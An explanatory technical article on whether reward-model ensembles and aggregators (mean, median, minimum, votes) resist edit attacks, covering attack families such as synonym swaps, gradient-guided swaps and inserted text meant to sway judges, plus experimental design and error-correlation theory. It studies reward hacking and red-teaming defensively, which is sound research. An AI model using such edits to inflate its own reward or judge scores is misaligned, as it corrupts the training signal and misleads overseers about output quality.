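# Do ensembles and aggregators make reward models harder to fool with edited text?

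## Reward models, ensembles, aggregators and edited text

A reward model is a language model that outputs a number instead of text. The number estimates how good a person would find a given response to a prompt. Developers use reward models because training a chatbot requires judging a very large number of responses, and human judgement is slow and expensive. But small changes to a response, some of them meaningless to a human reader, can raise its score without improving it, or even while making it worse. A natural remedy is to score each response with several reward models and combine the results, in the hope that a change that wrongly raises one model's score will not raise the others. Whether this works depends on how the models differ, the rule for combining their scores, and the edits made to the response.

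### Training on pairs

The usual training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one marked as better (the "chosen" response) and one as worse (the "rejected" response). The marks come from human annotators or, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes, from a carefully prompted language model. A developer takes an existing language model, swaps the layer that predicts the next word for one that yields a single number, and reads that number off at the last token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the whole network to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, which goes back to a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

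$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. When the scores are equal, the model assigns a 50% probability to the chosen response being better, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores one point higher, that probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31.

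The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. The formula also contains nothing about why annotators liked a response. Any feature that separates chosen from rejected text in the training data, such as accuracy or length, will lower the loss. A model whose score only rises with length will do well as long as the better answers in the data happen to be longer.

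A judge is a general language model that does the same job without this training. It receives one or two responses with instructions for assessing them, and returns a grade or a verdict. Generative reward models fall between the two. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes them as models that write a critique of a response and then produce a score from the critique.

### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser shifts the policy towards high-scoring responses. A penalty usually keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. If an odd turn of phrase earns an undeserved high score, the optimiser makes the policy produce it more often, and the error compounds. This can happen without a human attacker, so Tamber, Oyarhoseini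 and Lin (2026) treat the policy itself as the adversary in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy. The policy writes n candidate responses, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This favours responses whose scores are overestimates, and the bias grows with n. Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses contain a quirk that raises their score above all others. A user who gets one response per prompt sees the quirk about once in a hundred prompts. With 64 candidates per prompt, at least one contains the quirk about 47% of the time, and the system then returns a response that has it. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *VerifyBench* (2025) describes alongside best-of-n, keeps the highest-scoring outputs as training data for the next round, so the policy also learns the quirk.

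Scores are also used in evaluation, where an inflated score can change which of two systems looks better or which label a text receives. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had two language models independently judge whether each response to a factual question was accurate. They kept a label only where both models agreed, and spot-checked the results. The two judges form a small ensemble that requires agreement, a rule that discards responses on which they differ but keeps any on which both make the same mistake.

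### Ways to build an ensemble

The members of an ensemble all score the same text, and the ensemble is useful only if they differ. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls ensembles the predominant way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, using the variance across members. Methods for building an ensemble differ mainly in how much of their training the members share.

The simplest ensembles vary only the fine-tuning seed, the random number that sets the starting values of the new scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Coste, Anwar and colleagues built their standard ensemble this way in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training five members on the same data with the same settings. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) also varied the data. For each member, each comparison had an equal chance of being counted twice or left out. Other designs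 save memory by sharing more parameters among members. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024), the members can be separate final layers on one shared network, or small sets of added parameters (LoRA adapters) attached to it.

All these members share whatever their common pretrained model learned before fine-tuning. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the pretraining too. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, giving each copy its own random starting values and its own sample of the pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task. With the resulting 25 reward models per task and size, they could compare ensembles that vary in the fine-tuning seed with ensembles that vary in the pretraining seed. The models still shared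 the same architecture, text corpus and preference data.

Ensemble members from different model families can also differ in architecture and corpus. *BaseReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for images and text, combines models built on different pretrained networks (backbones). Two such models may still have been fine-tuned on the same public collection of comparisons.

Judges can be ensembled with fewer resources by prompting one model in several ways and counting each prompt as a member. Eisenstein and colleagues did something similar in their evaluations. They gave a prompted PaLM 2 model each pair of responses in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority. This guards against a bias towards whichever response comes first, but all sixteen votes come from the same parameters. How much members with separate origins differ in their mistakes has to be measured,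 because it can't be inferred from how the ensemble was built.

### Rules for combining the scores

The mean averages the members' scores. Coste and colleagues point out that one member that badly overestimates a response pulls the mean up, even if the others are accurate. The median takes the middle score, so in an ensemble of five, three members must overestimate a response to inflate the result. The minimum takes the lowest score, so a single member that does not overestimate the response is enough to keep the result down. However, one member that wrongly gives a good response a low score also lowers the result. Coste and colleagues call this rule worst-case optimisation and concede that its caution can reduce performance.

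Mean minus standard deviation lowers the combined score when members disagree. The score is $\bar{r} - \beta s$, where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the members' scores, $s$ is their standard deviation and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, often 1. Coste and colleagues instead subtract a multiple of the variance, the square of the standard deviation, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily and small ones very little. Suppose $k$ members agree exactly and an edit raises one member's score by $d$. The mean rises by $d/k$ and the standard deviation by $d\sqrt{k-1}/k$. With the standard deviation penalty, $\beta = 1$ and three or more members, the penalty increases more than the mean, so the edit lowers the combined score.

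A majority vote counts how many members score one response above the other and ignores the size of the difference. This makes the result hard to swing with one enormous score, but it also discards most of the information a policy could learn from. Learned weights keep the scores and average them, counting some members more than others. *BaseReward* tested weights based on each member's accuracy or average confidence margin on a validation set, and found no clear advantage over a plain average on ordinary benchmarks. Such weights reflect performance on the validation text, so unless that text includes attacks, they provide no direct evidence about which member best resists them.

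Several of these rules also need the members' scores to be on a common scale, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not provide. Adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a given prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between members. If one member's scores are all ten points above the others', the minimum will in practice never use that member. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the median and the minimum are meaningless under these conditions, and they add a small term to the loss that pushes the two scores in each training pair to sum to zero. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) rescales every model's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constants do not affect a vote, because each member's scores are compared only with each other. They also cancel when the mean is used to compare two responses to the same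 prompt.

Averaging the parameters of several models into one model is a different operation, although the literature often calls it weight averaging and the names invite confusion. *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025), a paper on machine learning in general, gives the relation as

$$f\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i\Big) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters of model $i$ and $f$ is the output. The approximation concerns models from similar training runs. The merged model costs no more to run than any one of its ingredients, which is the attraction. But it imitates only the mean, and it yields one score: there is no median or minimum to take and no disagreement to inspect. An attacker faces a single reward model again.

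### Kinds of edit

An edit attack starts from an existing text and searches for changes that raise its score without improving it. Suppose a response contains the sentence "The museum opens at nine and entry is free." The examples below are harmless and only illustrate the type of change.

| Attack family | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Character and word noise | The musuem opens at at nine and entry is free. |
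| Synonym or context-based substitution | The museum opens at nine and admission is free. |
| Gradient-guided token swap | The museum opens at lantern and entry is free. |
| Sentence insertion | The museum opens at nine and entry is free. Herons nest in tall trees. |
| Paraphrase | Entry to the museum costs nothing, and the doors open at nine. |

The families differ in how they find changes and what information they require. Noise requires only the scores, while substitution needs a source of plausible words. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), ranks the words in a text by how much the target's output changes when each is removed, then replaces the influential ones with near-synonyms of the same part of speech. Tamber and colleagues use a second language model to propose words that fit the context. Gradient-guided swaps require the target's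 parameters because they use the gradient to estimate how each possible replacement would change the score. The words selected this way may not make sense.

A paraphrase that keeps the meaning of a text should leave its reward unchanged. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) applies this principle to models that score reasoning step by step. In practice the score changes, and an attacker can generate many paraphrases and keep the one whose score rose.

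TextFooler comes from research on text classifiers. Jin and colleagues wanted edited text to keep its meaning and read naturally, so that a human would still give it the original label. An attack on a reward model does not always need to meet these conditions. If an attacker edits a bad response until it is garbled and it then outscores a good one, the garbling makes the model's failure more obvious. Tamber and colleagues therefore count a noise or substitution attack as successful when the edited rejected response scores above the chosen one. For sentence insertion, they add an unrelated sentence to the chosen response and count any rise in score as a success, so the success rates for the two kinds of attack are not directly comparable. Success rates also depend on the number of attempts and on whether the attacker optimises against one member of the ensemble or against the combined score.

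### Three members and two edits

To illustrate how the rules differ, suppose three reward models on a common scale score a chosen response 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2, and a rejected one 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. An attacker then edits the rejected response. One edit exploits a quirk of the first model and changes the scores to 6.0, 1.2 and 1.0. Another exploits a flaw all three share and changes the scores to 2.6, 2.4 and 2.7.

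| | Chosen | Rejected, before editing | Rejected, one member misled | Rejected, shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 1.00 | **2.73** | **2.57** |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 | **2.60** |
| Minimum | 1.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | **2.40** |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.84 | 0.92 | 0.42 | **2.44** |
| Votes for the rejected response | – | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | **3 of 3** |
| Standard deviation | 0.16 | 0.08 | 2.31 | 0.12 |

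Bold figures mark where the rejected response wins. When the edit misleads one member, only the mean fails, and anyone who looked at the standard deviation of 2.31 would notice a problem. If the weights are learned and the other two members split the remainder equally, the weighted average ranks the responses correctly only while the first member has less than about 18% of the weight.

The edited text that exploits the shared flaw outscores the chosen response under every rule in the table. It also does so under any weighted average, because its lowest score (2.4) is above the chosen response's highest (2.2). The ensemble members agree more closely on the edited text than on the chosen response, so their disagreement can't be used to detect the edit, and a stronger penalty for disagreement would widen the edited text's lead.

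## How to set up a fair comparison

The two edits in the three-member example were given in advance. A real attacker has to search for edits, and the search needs a target, a budget and a stopping rule. Anyone comparing an ensemble with a single reward model has to choose all three, as well as which single model to use and how to count the results. Some combinations of these choices determine the outcome before any data are collected.

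### What the attacker optimises against

In a hypothetical example, an attacker edits rejected responses until one reward model scores them above the chosen ones, and succeeds on 90% of prompts. An experimenter then scores the same edited texts with an ensemble of five models that includes the original, and they still beat the chosen responses on 40% of prompts. When the attacker repeats the search using the ensemble's combined score as the target, the attack succeeds on 80%. The ensemble's benefit is 50 points if measured with the reused edits, but 10 points if measured with the edits made against the ensemble.

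Both figures are correct. The 40% measures how often the other members share the errors that the attacker found in one of them. The 80% measures how hard it is to find errors that remain after aggregation. In RLHF the combined score is the training signal, so the policy always optimizes against it, as the attacker who reached 80% did. The 40% transfer figure is relevant to a developer who trains against one model and holds out the others as a check.

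An attacker who can't query the ensemble may develop attacks on a stand-in model. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026), which concerns language models that train on their own judgements, built attacks on one model and reused them on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, without querying it. Attacks built on a smaller Llama transferred better than attacks built on a Qwen model. But attacks can also transfer between less similar models. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026), perturbations made on a small open model also raised the scores that GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash gave. The result of a stand-in test therefore depends as much on how closely the stand-in resembles the ensemble's members as on the ensemble itself.

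*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tests attacks that insert text meant to sway a judge. A search-based version succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against a single judge, attacks transferred between open models 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, and the success rate against a committee of three models was 39.4%. The committee's lower rate is good evidence for committees if the search ran against the committee's own verdict, but if the attacks came from searches on single judges, it mostly shows that they transfer imperfectly.

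In research on image classifiers, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) found that combined defences were little stronger than their components once attacks targeted the combination. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

An adaptive attack has to be adapted to the aggregator. With the mean, the search can add up the members' scores. With the minimum, only the lowest-scoring member matters at each step, and that member keeps changing. A vote gives the same verdict for almost every small edit, so a search that uses only verdicts gets almost no guidance and may fail for that reason alone. An experimenter with access to the members should let the search use their underlying scores. The experimenter can also check the search by comparing it with transfer.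 The attacker could always submit the transferred edits, so a search against the combined score is inadequate if it does worse than they do.

### Which single model to compare with

The average member is the easiest baseline for an ensemble to beat. It measures the gain over picking a member at random, but most developers would pick the member that did best on validation data. The experimenter must also pick that member using separate prompts, because if the best of five is chosen on the test prompts, part of its lead is luck.

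Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared an ensemble with both its average member and its best member. Their judges selected one of 32 candidate answers to each school mathematics problem. If they had tested only one panel of each size, differences between the judges could have been mistaken for an effect of panel size, so they scored all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges and averaged the results for each size. The mean score of all five judges selected a correct answer for 10.0% of problems. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and 2.5 points better than the judge that had performed best on separate data (−0.8 to 6.7). The two estimates are similar, but only the interval for the average judge excludes zero.

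Running five ensemble members takes about five times as much compute as running one, so a fair comparison also includes a single model that takes as much compute to run as all five. A larger model is not always harder to fool, though. Tamber and colleagues attacked three sizes of one reward model, and the middle one generally resisted best. Another useful baseline is a single model trained on attacked text. This training takes extra compute once (about nine hours on four GPUs for their model with 3 billion parameters) but adds none per response. An ensemble that beats its average member but loses to this model is not worth the extra compute.

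A fair comparison between a committee of judges and a single judge requires equally careful prompts. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites tests in which the choice of prompt template alone shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. If the committee gets a careful template and the single judge a careless one, the template could account for the whole difference. The choice of model for the single judge also matters. The committee's 39.4% is well below the 73.8% it is compared with, but *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* also reports 25.3% to 45.7% for GPT-4 and Claude-3-Opus on their own, a range that includes the committee's result.

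### Equal edits, equal queries or equal compute

Tamber and colleagues' search keeps the 16 best versions of a text, tries 16 changes to each, and repeats this for up to 512 steps, producing up to about 131,000 candidates per text. Scoring that many candidates with an ensemble of five reward models takes about 655,000 model runs. If an experimenter allows the same compute for attacking the ensemble as for attacking a single model, the attack on the ensemble can run only a fifth as many steps. The ensemble will then look more robust even if it is no harder to fool per query.

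Which budget to hold equal depends on who runs the models. Equal queries are fair when the attacker doesn't run them. A scoring service charges per query, however many models it uses, and in RLHF the policy gets one score per response while the developer runs the ensemble members. Equal compute makes sense when attackers run their own copies of the members. Comparing at equal edits shows how much of the text must change, but little about how many queries or how much compute it takes to find the changes.

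Two systems can also differ much more under a small attack budget than under a larger one. Tamber and colleagues attacked two search-engine models with character and word noise, one trained to resist it and one not. With about 8,000 candidates per text, the attack succeeded 72.2% of the time on the untrained model and 9.3% on the trained one. With 131,000 candidates, it succeeded 99.7% and 78.0% of the time, so the apparent benefit of training shrank from 63 percentage points to 22. Very large budgets can hide differences, because two systems look alike when both fail almost every time. Counting the steps an attack needs to succeed helps, but Tamber and colleagues record each failed attack as 512 steps, which understates how long the search would have needed. The best remedy is to plot attack success against budget for both systems.

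### Scores on a common scale

Reward models differ in both the mean and the spread of their scores. Suppose an ensemble has three members, and A's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, while B's and C's each have a standard deviation of 1. An edit raises A's score by 5 points and lowers B's and C's by 2 each. The raw average rises by a third of a point, even though A's score rose by only half a standard deviation and the other two fell by two standard deviations each. If the experimenter first divides each score by that member's standard deviation, the average falls by about 1.2. Without this step, the ensemble's score mostly reflects A's, and an experiment would wrongly suggest that ensembles don't help.

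Afrin and Shihab fit each judge's centre and scale on data they use for nothing else. Fitting them on attacked texts would favour the ensemble, because a badly fooled member produces some huge scores that widen its measured spread. Dividing its scores by that spread then shrinks its influence exactly where it errs. Afrin and Shihab warn that replacing scores with ranks does not solve the problem, since a difference of one rank may be large for one judge and trivial for another. They suggest learning a mapping from each judge's scores to a shared target on held-out data.

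### What counts as success

If an attack succeeds when a rejected response outscores the chosen one, the result depends on the score gap before the edit. Tamber and colleagues drop every prompt on which any of their reward models already prefers a rejected response, then attack all the models on the same 100 remaining prompts. This keeps a model from counting as fooled before any edit. But all the models get the remaining prompts right, so the success rates may not hold for harder prompts.

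Counting any rise in score as a success avoids the dependence on the gap but ignores the size of the rise. Suppose edits push each member's score up or down at random. Averaging five independent members cuts the typical change by more than half, but the average still rises half the time. The success rate is therefore 50% for both the ensemble and a single member, and the results don't show the ensemble's benefit.

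The criterion closest to what developers fear is that an edit raises the reward score and lowers the gold score. This criterion requires a trustworthy gold score. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the gold score looks exactly like an error shared by all judges, because the experimenter subtracts the same wrong number from every judge's score. This makes averaging look less useful than it is. A gold model that shares the ensemble members' flaws makes averaging look more useful than it is, because an edit that fools the ensemble also raises the gold score, and the experimenter records an improvement instead of a successful attack.

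*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how badly a faulty judge can distort the success rates of attacks that try to get harmful answers out of chatbots. In these tests, an automatic judge decides whether an answer is harmful. Human labellers checked 6,642 answers that one such judge had flagged and, by the paper's counts, found 1,437 of them harmful, about 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). Multiplying each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful, changed the ranking. In the case the paper highlights, a best-of-n attack went from the highest success rate to the lowest. That attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so it accumulates false alarms much as best-of-n sampling accumulates overestimates.

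Averaging several judges did not help. The average showed no clear relation to the human ratings, and on some requests the judges were almost unanimous and wrong. But the labellers saw only flagged answers, so the correction removes false alarms without restoring successes that the judge missed. The near-chance accuracy that gives the paper its title also applies to answers that had already misled or convinced one judge, which are probably harder than average. A comparison of reward models should therefore include hand checks of a sample of both successes and failures, done separately for the ensemble and the single model because the edits that fool them will differ.

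### Whether the edit changed what the text deserves

An edit can also raise the score by actually improving the response. If a rejected response gives the wrong opening time for a museum and a word swap happens to correct it, the score should rise.

Research on text classifiers went through a version of this problem. TextFooler and similar attacks swapped words for supposed synonyms and often changed the verdict of BERT, a widely used language model, more than 80% of the time. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked crowdworkers whether individual swaps from four attacks preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. For TextFooler, which did best, only 24% of the swaps shown in context scored above 5, the level of "somewhat agree". Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues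 called an attack valid only if every swap was. If each swap is valid with probability $p$ and an attack makes $i$ swaps with probability $p(i)$, the valid share is

$$\sum_i p(i)\,p^i$$

With $p = 0.24$, an attack that swaps two words is valid about 6% of the time, and one that swaps three about 1%. Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks, across the actual mix, did not preserve meaning. The formula assumes that swaps are independent. Hauser and colleagues admit this is false, but argue that the true share of valid attacks is probably even lower. Success rates also fell steeply when they required swapped words to be more alike. For one attack that used a language model to propose words, the success rate on news articles fell from 79% to 21%.

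That critique applies only partly to reward models, because a garbled rejected response should still lose to a good one. The experimenter should mainly check whether people who don't know which text was attacked still prefer the chosen response. Tamber and colleagues note that some of their context-based swaps may be legitimate, so a small rise in score would not be an error. The risk of mistaking a real improvement for an error may be greater for the more robust system, because a longer search changes more words and has more chances to improve the text. Hauser and colleagues warn that raters who compare two long documents tend to miss small changes, so the experimenter should point out the changed passages.

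### Prompts, not attempts

Three edited responses to each of 100 prompts make 300 attempts, but the attempts are not independent. If the chosen response has only a slightly higher score, all three edited responses may overtake it. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of attempts per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, chosen for illustration, the 300 attempts carry as much information as 150 independent ones. With the same correlation and 100 inserted sentences per prompt, 10,000 attempts would carry only as much information as about 198 independent ones. Tamber and colleagues avoid the problem by combining the results for each prompt before testing.

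Both systems should also face the same prompts. Suppose that attacks fool a single model on 50 of 100 prompts and an ensemble on 40. If the experimenter ignores the fact that both systems faced the same prompts, the 95% interval for the ensemble's benefit runs from about −4 to 24 points. Suppose also that the attacks fool both systems on 38 prompts, only the single model on 12, and only the ensemble on 2. Comparing the systems prompt by prompt then narrows the interval to about 3 to 17 points, enough to conclude that the ensemble helps. In practice, the experimenter can get such an interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random with replacement, keeping all the edits for a prompt together, recomputing the difference, and repeating this many times. Afrin and Shihab get their intervals by resampling their 120 test prompts.

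Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, built a paired test for reward models. For each pair of responses, they compute the model's confidence in the chosen response over the rejected one, $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, before and after a change to the text. The effect size is the mean drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. To test whether the mean drop could be due to chance, they flip the signs of the individual drops at random, since a drop is as likely as a rise if there is no systematic effect. If $c$ of $B$ rounds of random flips give a test statistic at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$.

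They applied this to 26 reward models, 10 kinds of change and 5 sets of prompts, which makes 1,300 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 65 would come out significant even if no change had any effect. To address this, they use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of findings that are false. It divides the changes into two groups, noise in the prompt and restyling of the response, and sets a looser threshold for the group where real effects seem more common.

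On chat prompts, replacing key words with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of the 26 models. The effect was smaller on mathematics and code. Zang and colleagues also trained policies with ten of the reward models, and the reward models with larger measured weaknesses produced worse policies under perturbed training (rank correlation −0.88). They had picked five low-risk and five high-risk models, which tends to strengthen a correlation. They also did not search for the most damaging edits, so an attacker may still be able to fool a model that passes.

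An experimenter could run the same test on an ensemble by treating it as one more model, with the combined score as its output. They must then compare the ensemble's drop directly with the single model's drop, because finding a significant drop in one but not the other does not establish that the two drops differ.

| Design choice | Likely bias |
|---|---|
| Show the ensemble edits made against one member | Overstates the ensemble's benefit against a determined attacker |
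| Build the attack on a stand-in unlike the members | Overstates the robustness of whatever it tests |
| Compare with the average member only | Overstates the gain over a well-chosen single model |
| Pick the best member on the test prompts | Understates the ensemble's benefit |
| Hold compute equal against an attacker who pays per query | Favours the ensemble by shortening the search |
| Average raw scores | Lets the member with the widest spread decide the result |
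| Count any rise in score | Hides a reduction in the size of the errors |
| Use a gold model related to the members | Hides successful attacks on the ensemble |
| Skip the human check on edited texts | Counts real improvements as successful attacks |
| Treat every attempt as independent | Makes the intervals too narrow |

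## What averaging can and cannot remove in theory

Averaging reduces error to the extent that the members' mistakes cancel, which depends on how strongly those mistakes are correlated. To make this precise, Afrin and Shihab write member $j$'s score for a response $a$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r_j(x,a) = q(x,a) + b_j(x) + e_j(x,a)$$

where $q$ is the response's true quality, $b_j$ is an offset that the member adds to every response to that prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that varies between responses. If a member marks all poems half a point too low, the half point belongs in $b_j$, and it can't change which of two poems that member prefers. The errors $e_j$ average zero over the responses the policy normally writes, because $b_j$ absorbs any other average.

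### The variance of an average

Suppose $J$ members each have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the sum of their errors is made up of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, which average $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $J^2$ gives the variance of the mean error:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

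With four members, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance is 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. Four independent members would have brought it down to 0.25. The effective number of judges expresses the same result as a head count:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

Here the four members reduce the variance only as much as 1.6 independent members would. The denominator is the same correction used to discount repeated attempts on one prompt, and Afrin and Shihab trace it to a 1965 textbook on survey sampling.

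| Members | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| 8 | 4.71 | 1.78 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 6.40 | 1.88 | 1.10 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

As $J$ grows, the variance approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ and the effective number approaches $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of any size reduces variance no more than two independent members would. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) derives the same limit and uses it to justify panels of only three judges.

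When members are unequally noisy, a plain average can be worse than the best member. For example, if two members have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, their mean has a variance of 1.25, so using the first member alone would be better. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce the variance to 0.8. Afrin and Shihab give the general rule for choosing such weights from the members' error covariances.

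### Shared error and disagreement

The correlation has a simple interpretation if each member's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and a private part $u_j$, all independent of one another. The mean keeps all of $c$ and averages out the private parts. Disagreement $D$, measured here as the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean, contains only the private parts, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the distances unchanged:

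$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Two ensembles can each have four members with an error variance of 1 but differ in how much of that variance the members share. If the shared part is 0.9 and the private part is 0.1, the mean's error variance is 0.925 and the expected disagreement is 0.075. If the proportions are reversed, the mean's error variance is 0.325 and the expected disagreement is 0.675. The second ensemble is much safer, even though its members disagree nine times as much.

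As the three-member example showed, the median and minimum do no better than the mean against a flaw that all members share. An edit that adds $c$ to every member's score raises the mean, median and minimum by exactly $c$.

On any single text, the squared error of the mean equals the members' average squared error minus their disagreement, an identity that *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits to Krogh and Vedelsby. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends it to many other measures of error. Suppose the rejected response in the earlier three-member example deserves a score of 1.0. After the edit that misleads one member, the average squared error is 8.35 and the disagreement is 5.34, so the mean's squared error is 3.00. After the edit that exploits the shared flaw, the average squared error is 2.47 and the disagreement is only 0.02, so the mean's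 squared error is 2.45.

The ensemble's squared error can't be negative, so disagreement among its members can't exceed their average squared error. If the members disagree a lot, some of them must be wrong about the score. But they can also agree closely and all be very wrong, because low disagreement only means that the ensemble's error is close to the members' average error.

Ensemble members can disagree strongly without affecting the ranking. If one member marks all poems two points too low, the members disagree on every poem, but the mean still ranks the poems as it would without the offset. Errors that all members share can also cancel when two texts are compared, if they affect both texts equally. This may be why *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of language models that simulate users, found that disagreement predicted errors in the difference between two estimates better than errors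 in the estimates themselves. But an edit attack changes only one of the two texts, so a shared error that the edit triggers doesn't cancel.

### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared part

Suppose half of the candidate responses compliment the user, and every member scores those responses one point higher on average. Perhaps compliments make a response one point better. Or perhaps they are worthless and every member overrates them. The scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that this ambiguity is general:

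1. Take any set of scores, and suppose that qualities $q$, offsets $b_j$ and errors $e_j$ produced them.
2. Choose any function $h$ that assigns a number to each response and averages zero over the candidates. In the example, $h$ is +0.5 for responses with a compliment and −0.5 for the rest.
3. Add $h$ to every response's quality and subtract it from every member's error. Each score is now $(q+h) + b_j + (e_j-h)$, which equals the original score, and the errors still average zero.
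4. Anything computed from the scores is therefore the same as before, although the true qualities and the shared error have changed.

A more sophisticated aggregator cannot by itself correct a flaw that every member shares, because the mean, the median, the minimum and any learned rule all take the same scores as input. Adding a member without the flaw would create disagreement, but a developer could not tell from the scores whether that member or the majority was right. That requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact checker, or an assumption about the form of the shared errors. Afrin and Shihab cite CARE, a method that uses such assumptions to estimate shared errors without labels.

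Outside evidence is noisy too, and independent noise in a gold score looks like an error that the ensemble's members share. Afrin and Shihab remove this effect by using two gold scores. They measure the ensemble's error against each and take the covariance of the two results. Independent noise in the two scores does not add to this covariance on average. They simulated the ensemble of four with a correlation of 0.5, whose true error variance is 0.625. When the noise in each gold score had a variance of 1, the estimate was 1.626 with one gold score and 0.623 with two. The method works only if the errors in the two gold scores are independent, which is more plausible for an exact checker and a held-out judge than for two related language models.

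### Picking the best of K candidates

Variance describes the error on a typical response, but an optimiser looks for untypical ones. Afrin and Shihab therefore bound the error on the response that an ensemble picks from $K$ candidates. They assume that the scores are on a common scale and that the candidates come from a fixed distribution over which the errors average zero. They also assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more likely than a normal distribution with some variance $v$ would allow. If the errors are normal, $v$ is simply the variance of the mean error. Under these assumptions, the expected amount by which the ensemble overrates its pick is at most

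$$\bar b + \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where $\bar b$ is the average offset for the prompt and log is the natural logarithm. To derive the second term, let $z_k$ be the ensemble's error on candidate $k$. For any positive $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big] \le \frac{\log K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The first step holds because the largest of several positive numbers can't exceed their sum, and the second follows from the sub-Gaussian assumption. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log K/v}$ minimizes the right-hand side and gives the bound. The candidates' errors need not be independent.

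On average, the pick's quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The leading factor of 2 is there because the ensemble may both overrate its pick and underrate the best candidate. The average offset drops out because it is the same for every candidate.

For one member with normal errors of variance 1 and 32 candidates, the overrating bound is 2.63 (ignoring offsets). For the ensemble of four, with variance 0.625, it is 2.08, and it rises to 2.63 at 256 candidates. In general, an ensemble's bound with $K^{J_{\text{eff}}}$ candidates equals one member's bound with $K$. With a correlation of 0.5, even an ensemble of unlimited size would reach 2.63 at 1,024 candidates, far fewer than a typical edit search tries.

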